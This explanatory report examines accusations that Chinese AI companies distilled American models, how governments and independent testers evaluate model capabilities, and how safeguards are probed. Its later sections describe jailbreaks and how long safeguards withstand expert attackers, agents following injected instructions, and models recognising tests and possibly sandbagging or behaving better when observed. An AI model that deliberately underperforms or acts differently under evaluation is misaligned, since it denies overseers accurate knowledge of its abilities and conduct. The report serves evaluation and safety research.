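An exchange can be a one-line answer or a whole computer program, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the amount of training data. In Interconnects, Lambert made a rough conversion to tokens, assuming an average of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax together had about 16.4 million exchanges, which gives 164 to 410 billion tokens, close to the article's figure of 150 to 400 billion.

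This would be a very large fine-tuning set. The one for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build, had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained R1's smaller students on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at around 4 billion tokens. If those examples averaged 8,000 tokens each, they would total 6.4 billion.

The estimate depends almost entirely on t, which Lambert assumed rather than measured. Long programming sessions can reach 10,000 tokens or more. But if the average exchange yielded only 1,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be about 16 billion, close to the size of Olmo 3's set.

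Lambert considered DeepSeek's share too small to matter and thought a small team had probably been experimenting. But by his own assumption about length, 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below Epoch AI's figure for the R1 examples. DeepSeek's exchanges were probably shorter than he assumed, because a grade or a rewritten question takes few words, but the same count can easily look trivial or substantial.

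### Alibaba, Moonshot and the White House

The White House made its first general accusation in the April 2026 memo by Michael Kratsios. According to Axios, Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as providers got better at detecting distillation. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports.

In a June letter to the Senate, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation and reported 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). This was more than the February total for all three companies.

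The White House made its most specific accusation on 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, to develop K3. He said the company had an internal platform that let it switch between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Johnson notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this, and that Moonshot did not answer a request for comment before publication. Moonshot had acknowledged on its website that K3 still trailed Fable 5 overall.

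Lambert doubts the accusation because of the dates. Collecting a teacher's answers is an early step in post-training, and a developer then needs time to filter them, train on them and refine the model with reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 came out too late to have much effect on K3 or on Z.AI's GLM-5.2, though it could help later models. This informed judgement about timing doesn't rule out that Moonshot collected answers from Fable 5 or added some at a late stage, but the White House made the stronger claim that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to develop K3.

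### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The US government's fullest public account of these campaigns is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, and they recommend defences to American providers.

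For each company, the agencies list American models that it distilled. These lists make the advisory much more specific than earlier government statements and let readers check some of the claims against public release dates.

The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek had released the first version of V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. At least eight of the twelve American models came out after that, including these six:

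| Model on DeepSeek's list | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

None of these can have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may be referring to later versions, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released several new versions of V3 that year. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were released after the reported period ended in mid-2025. Either the dates are wrong or the list includes models from a later campaign.

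The list also leaves out o1, the model at the centre of the original suspicion. It includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available before R1, but these models don't produce separate reasoning traces. The list therefore doesn't support the claim that R1 learned from OpenAI's hidden reasoning, though DeepSeek could have used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o in other ways.

The agencies' claim about MiniMax has a similar problem. They say the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. The claim could be true of M2.1, which followed in December.

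Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may download it, run it themselves and use it commercially, and the licence does not forbid training another model on its answers. Using it requires no false account. The list also includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and names one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies may have compiled the list from records of every American model that Moonshot used, without separating permitted uses from forbidden ones.

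The companies may be guilty despite these errors. Intelligence agencies often withhold details to protect their sources, and a careless list can be based on good evidence. But the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot don't give the number of exchanges, so a reader has little besides the lists to judge them by.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Epoch AI had earlier checked the figure against the technical details in DeepSeek's V3 report. Training took about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so the 14.8 trillion tokens in the dataset took 2.66 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.3 million at $2 an hour. The published figure is therefore plausible for the final training run, but it covers only that run. It would be misleading as the total cost of developing the model whether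 or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

Finally, the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. This doesn't follow, because a company can query another model on a huge scale and still get most of its own model's ability from pre-training and reinforcement learning. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February that he does not consider distillation a crucial factor even in the post-training of the Chinese models, though he also thinks Anthropic is right to be concerned.

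### Seven companies in Anthropic's second report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Five of them are also in the government's advisory. Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report, and StepFun appears only in the advisory. The two lists are not fully independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed hard for the government's investigation, according to Caixin Global (2026).

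Anthropic's two reports give these numbers of exchanges:

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million (May to July 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July 2026) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July 2026) |
| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July 2026) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April 2026) |
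| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

DeepSeek's new figure is about 80 times the February count, which Lambert, Sokhansanj and other commentators relied on when they played down the company's use of Claude. Alibaba's new figure is more than five times the one in Anthropic's June letter. The campaign may have grown after the letter, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba.

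The counts also cover very different activities. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may only have served customers. DeepSeek also forwarded selected customers' requests. Xiaomi sent Claude saved conversations between its users and its own models. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

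SenseTime bought some of its data from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. A company that does this may appear in few or none of a provider's logs, so a provider that counts the company's exchanges can greatly underestimate how much data the company has.

MiniMax is the least certain case. Anthropic says the company set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect training data. The suspicion is reasonable, but reselling American models to people who cannot buy them directly may also be profitable in itself.

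Sokhansanj, writing in July, saw no evidence that distillers were getting full traces of hidden reasoning. Anthropic now states in the report that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI all collected reasoning traces from Claude, and that some of their techniques worked even though its defences blocked the vast majority of attempts in one test. Anthropic has an interest in making distillation look serious, but this claim is more credible than one that only helps the company, because Anthropic is also admitting a failure of its own protections.

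However, the report does not support the White House's account of Kimi K3. Anthropic says the campaigns since February targeted its Opus models, and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable. In that case, Z.AI tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, found that the safeguards were spoiling the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The government may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, or Moonshot may have reached Fable through a cloud company that doesn't share customers' prompts with Anthropic. Neither has published anything that would settle the matter.

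### What a provider can know

Even when a provider identifies who sent queries, it usually can't see whether the sender trained a model on the answers, because any training happens on someone else's computers.

SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so some of the evidence about training passed through Anthropic's own systems. Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal tools for building models. Anthropic states that Alibaba used the collected reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, a claim that query counts alone could not support.

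Forwarded requests also contained information about the people who wrote them. According to Anthropic, one Moonshot user, probably connected with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a single person. A request forwarded by DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. In principle, customers could confirm that their requests had reached Claude by comparing their own records with Anthropic's, but no such comparison is public.

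Anthropic also reports that distillation in its own research produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It does not describe the experiments, so the report adds little to the published studies of how much a student model can learn.

The accusers have commercial and political interests. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. Lambert relies on other models' answers to build open models, which gives him some reason to see distillation as normal. A court could compel the parties to produce records, but American companies have preferred lobbying to lawsuits, according to a Chinese compliance professional who spoke to Caixin Global.

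The published evidence makes it very likely that several Chinese companies queried Claude on a large scale despite Anthropic's ban. The evidence is strongest where Anthropic reports links to named staff or to a company's own software.

### Chinese replies and American practice

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations in general terms. Its first direct response to the claims about Kimi K3 came from the Ministry of Commerce. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The two statements are compatible, although the second defends the practice that the first denies.

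The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards, according to the German broadcaster DW. Whether the comparison is fair depends on which models the ministry meant. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models under licences that allow others to build on them, whereas Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude at all.

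The day after the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged Washington not to make "unfounded accusations". She attributed China's progress to "self-reliance" and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). According to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026), neither the ministry nor, as far as is publicly known, any of the companies answered the agencies' specific claims. A rebuttal could have started with the release dates. The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has good reasons to say little.

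Alibaba did not respond in June when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked about Anthropic's letter. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

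American companies disagree about how to treat distillation. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. In it, they urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection, Caixin Global reports. In August Meta released a model called Muse Glimmer and openly described using distillation throughout its training. This shows that the technique is normal in the United States, but it does not show that Meta used a rival's model without permission.

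There is better evidence that Americans have also trained models on outputs from commercial APIs without clear permission. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that university researchers and open-model developers in the United States used to worry that this broke the providers' terms. The worry faded during 2024, and he knows of no action against the smaller developers. The Chinese campaigns therefore differ mostly in their scale and their use of false identities.

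### Z.AI's late model

If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, better defences should slow them down. The first report of such an effect appeared on 26 November 2026 in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters account published by The Business Times. Two people familiar with the matter said that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did not immediately comment.

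This claim rests on one anonymous source, and "partly" allows for other causes. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.AI's previous base model, and a model of that size could be late for many reasons. The same source expected new American restrictions on overseas computing power to delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot warned in the same article that the time between its major releases could double to a year, but that warning also concerned computing power, not distillation.

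Three days before the article appeared, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If so, the company can still improve its models while the defences are in place, though it may have collected the training data before the defences were tightened.

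## Capability probing by governments and independent testers

Outsiders can check Z.AI's claim that GLM-5.4 matches much larger models by giving the model a set of tasks and counting how many it solves. This is capability probing, and testers call one round of it an evaluation. Governments evaluate foreign models to find out how far a rival country's AI has advanced and how dangerous its models might be. Independent firms do similar work for AI developers and the public.

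### How an evaluation runs

A tester first chooses the tasks. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.AI model, on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. They range from 30 mathematics problems to 489 faults to repair in real software. Most of these benchmarks are public, so the answers can end up in a model's training data, and a model that has memorised an answer gets credit for a skill it may lack. CAISI therefore keeps some tasks private. In its PortBench benchmark, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

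The tester then tries to draw out the model's best performance, which is elicitation. On mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from Z.AI that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. For longer tasks, software called a scaffold lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. CAISI gave each model a budget, which it measured in weighted tokens:

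budget used = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

The limit was a million weighted tokens for a set of hacking puzzles and half a million for the software faults. A model that needed more tokens to solve a problem would have failed it. CAISI's scores on the software faults tend to be lower than other testers', and it thinks this is probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets.

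Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit based on how many milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running an attacker's code.

Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so it looks much stronger on a best-of-ten score than on an average.

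Finally, a score is only an estimate, because a different set of similar tasks would have given a slightly different result. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. The standard error, a measure of how much the score would typically vary, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives roughly 50 to 70%. A second model that solved 66 of the tasks might be no better than the first. Testing on four times as many tasks would halve the interval's width.

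GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking puzzles. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points, matching the one CAISI reports, and a 95% interval of about 34 to 45%. When a benchmark is too easy, strong models score so close together that chance can decide their ranking. On 58 mathematics problems, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, although Mythos Preview was far ahead in programming and hacking.

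The interval doesn't cover differences in how testers set up the model. In CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, reported 24% for the same model. Chance could just about explain the gap, and so could a small change in the set-up.

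To combine several benchmarks into one number, CAISI borrows item response theory from school testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

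A model's overall score can obscure large differences between subjects. V4 Pro solved 96% of the problems in one mathematics competition but only about 32% of the hacking puzzles, so its overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted five subjects equally.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

An evaluation can establish that a model has an ability, by showing that it solves a new task, but not that it lacks one. A model that fails might still have succeeded with a better prompt, a better scaffold or a larger budget.

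UK AISI and CAISI had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in an exercise called The Last Ones. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and reached step 17 of 32 on average. This shows that K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%.

K3 did not run an attacker's code on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20. If K3's true success rate were p, the chance of 41 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁴¹, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 7%. K3 might therefore still succeed on as many as one such flaw in fourteen with the same set-up. This limit does not apply if K3 has more time or better tools.

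Refusals can also lower a capability score. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' additional filters switched off, but it left every model's trained refusals in place. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove those refusals with further training, and the model might then perform better than it did in CAISI's tests.

Most benchmarks also leave out the person using the model, although a model that fails alone may help an expert succeed. In November, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, opened draft guidance on this problem for public comment, titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a model improves what people can do, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.

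A model can also do better in a test than it would in practice. The Last Ones, for example, has no active defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and includes a path deliberately built for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone has given it a way in.

### What CAISI has published about Chinese models

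The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Its main reports on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI models up to July 2026 are:

| Published | Model | How CAISI ran it | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Not stated in the public summary | Performance, cost, security and censorship | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
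| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated | Four technical subjects and censorship | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | On cloud servers that CAISI operated | Five technical subjects and cost | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | From downloaded weights | Capabilities, security and safeguards | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
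| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Not stated | Cyber capabilities | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the best US models |

All these developers publish their weights, so CAISI often doesn't need their APIs. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and didn't query Z.AI's API, so Z.AI couldn't see the questions or change the model during the test. CAISI reproduced two of Z.AI's own benchmark results to check that it had installed the model correctly. It warns that tests through the API could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

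CAISI used APIs to test the American models, but ordinary customers could not have repeated its capability tests because the public versions keep the filters that CAISI had switched off. The report therefore compares a Chinese model that anyone can run with versions of American models that very few people can use.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the September 2025 evaluation a political message, saying it showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. Some of the benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't repeat every test.

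The language of a question can also change the result. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A tester who used only English would have missed most of this agreement. CAISI also called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks, but that description fits only one of the two cyber benchmarks. Both models scored 40% on that benchmark, while on the other K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

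DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro trails the American frontier by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI estimated eight months. CAISI's figure is less open to selective reporting because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

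The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the task. V4 Pro equalled GPT-5.5 on one set of mathematics problems and came within six points of it on graduate-level science, but on the private PortBench it scored 44% against 78%. V4 Pro's training may have prepared it for well-known public tests. But it also trailed by 39 points on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. It may be weaker at some kinds of long task. V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

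UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before its weights were due. They probably accessed it through an API or another hosted service. They say that the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone.

Chinese models have since improved. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and NIST identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). The committee adds that an American developer found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's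 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

It is uncertain how much CAISI will publish in future. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, the centre has no permanent leader, its staff now report informally to a White House office, and it has stopped publishing its research. The last claim seems too broad, since NIST lists a publication on GLM-5.3 as well as the November guidance. But Congress asked in August why reports on some systems had stopped appearing. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

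### Britain, Japan and China

Nearly all frontier models are developed outside Britain. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The developers of closed models cooperate with some of this work. In the joint study of Kimi K3, for example, the American models ran without their usual filters.

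UK AISI has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. Defenders can use this gap as a rough estimate of how long they have before attackers can get similar capabilities without a provider's safeguards, and four months is a short time for a hospital or bank to repair old software.

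Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

Chinese state-linked bodies have also tested American models. In July 2025, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covered American closed models as well as Chinese ones. The laboratory measured risks such as hacking, persuasion and help with biological weapons, and concluded that no model had crossed its "red lines". For biological and chemical risks, however, it could not rule out that most of the models had passed a lower warning threshold. The laboratory could not download the closed models, so it had to query them through an API or a similar service. Chinese testers therefore depend on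 API access much more than CAISI does, although OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

### The EU's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the legal right to evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the documents it has requested are not enough to determine whether the provider is complying with the law. The office may also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

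The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but its timetable allowed the Commission to enforce them only from 2 August 2026. No evaluation under Article 92 appears to be public so far.

AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. A company may get useful advice from a voluntary testing partner, but sharing a model with the AI Office may help build a case against the company. The article contrasts the EU's published legal powers with a US executive order of June 2026, which provides for voluntary government previews of new models and uses a classified threshold to decide which models qualify.

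A provider's own government can also cut off a foreign tester's access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by suspending it for every customer. The EU's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect at the time, but a similar order today could forbid a provider to give the AI Office access that the office can now demand under European law.

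### What deeper access adds

A tester with an ordinary API account has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and observe outputs. Hurel and colleagues define grey-box access as a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as its raw scores for each token. White-box access covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. By this definition, CAISI had only partial white-box access to GLM-5.2, because Z.AI had published the weights but not the training data. CAISI therefore could not search that data for benchmark answers.

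*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, instead of trying prompts one at a time. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether it has an ability it normally refuses to use, or examine its internal activity for signs of knowledge its answers don't reveal. Documents about how the developer built and tested the model can point the auditor towards likely weaknesses.

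Black-box tests remain useful despite these strong reasons for deeper access. They measure the product customers use, including its filters. If a model performs a task in a black-box test, that is enough to show it can do the task. Deeper access helps most when a model appears unable to do something dangerous and the tester needs to know whether it really is unable.

Providers have security reasons to limit outside testers' access. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support and drew on 39 experts, identify seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including model theft, stolen login details, and "capability reconstruction", which is close to distillation. An evaluation firm that holds a company's unreleased model also becomes an attractive target for spies. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box methods through a controlled interface without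 receiving the weights.

There is still no agreement on how much access is enough. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

### When the test misleads

Some models can recognise tests, because evaluation tasks often have tidy instructions and artificial settings, and benchmark questions may be familiar from training. A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly, which testers call sandbagging. If it recognises a test of its conduct, it might behave better than usual and look safer than it is.

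Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, reports that Kimi K3 recognised almost all of its tests, often quite specifically. This makes good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't mean that K3 deliberately changed its answers, since Anzen found the same awareness in cases where the model behaved well. Anzen also found that rates of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations of the model, so a single figure for K3 would mean little without the settings that produced it. Anzen has published its logs, so others can check its claims.

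A provider can also mislead testers by giving them a different model from the one its customers use. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in LMArena, a popular public ranking, but the version people could download was different. A provider could do the same less openly through an API if it recognised a tester's account, which is easy when a government institute pays under its own name.

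Even without any such intention, an API may give access to something other than the advertised model. Hosting companies often compress models to save money, which can change the results. Some of Anzen's figures for refusals and knowledge partly reflected filters that the hosting provider had added. Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. If so, a tester who used their APIs might have been measuring Claude on some of the questions. There is no evidence that this happened in the joint study of K3, and the institutes can now repeat their tests on K3's published weights.

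When a model's weights are public, testers can look for such differences by comparing the API's answers with those of a downloaded copy. They have to rely on indirect evidence if the model is closed. The signature that Finlayson and colleagues found in token probabilities could reveal a substitution, but most frontier APIs no longer return the data needed to check for it.

### Intelligence services

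Very little is public about intelligence services probing foreign models, though a government would want to know what a rival's models could contribute to hacking or weapons research. The House committees that investigated Chinese models received classified briefings and added a classified annex to their November 2026 report, but the public cannot tell from either whether American agencies run such tests.

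The best-known public case of state-linked use of a foreign model involved hacking rather than capability probing. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used a commercial model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Any measurement of the model's abilities would have been incidental. An agency that only wanted to measure a closed model could keep the scores to itself. If the model were open-weight, the agency could test it on its own computers, and the developer would have no record of the test.

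## Safeguard probing: finding out what a model refuses

CAISI tested American models with their providers' filters switched off, so its scores don't show how much of a model's ability an ordinary customer could use. A tester has to probe the safeguards to find that out.

### Measuring a safeguard, getting past it and doing harm

A tester can measure how often a safeguard holds by sending requests that the model should refuse and counting the failures. If the model refuses all of 300 such requests, the tester can be fairly confident, by the same calculation as for Kimi K3's 41 failures on ExploitBench, that the model fails on fewer than about 1% of requests like these. But the tester has learned little about how the model would respond to someone determined to get past the safeguard.

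Someone trying to get past a safeguard needs only one success and can keep changing the request until something works. A method that gets past a safeguard is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Whoever finds one might report, publish, sell or use it. Harm follows only when someone acts on the model's answers, usually where the provider can't see it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that models will help them with weapons and attacks.

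A provider's log showing many refusals and then an answer could come from a researcher estimating a failure rate, a tester looking for a weakness to report, or a criminal who has just found one. Safeguards can't always distinguish between these users either. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of such fallbacks was 100%.

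People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. A researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's protections, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher's post did not show this. The researcher had overcome refusals by the model itself, whereas Anthropic relies on separate classifiers to stop the most dangerous requests. Anthropic counts a bypass as a true jailbreak only if it defeats those classifiers and gives meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

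### How long safeguards withstand experts

The main official figures come from the British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that a company's policies prohibit. They found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, and the answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

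Safeguards became harder to break. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new jailbreak.

This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it covers only two systems, which the institute does not name. They may have come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't necessarily show progress from one generation of a model to the next. It took seven hours to discover the jailbreak, but once someone publishes it, other people may need only minutes, as in the first test. A novice would probably take much longer than the institute's experts. In joint work, Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the AI Security Institute's testers non-public details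 of their safeguards, which an ordinary API customer wouldn't have.

Safeguards improved unevenly across subjects and models. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and testers often found it much easier to get help with other forbidden subjects. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models were particularly hard to protect because users can cheaply train them not to refuse.

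More capable models were not reliably safer either. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

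The strongest safeguards have since improved further. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. In July, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. The estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) vary by more than a factor of 100. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for far less.

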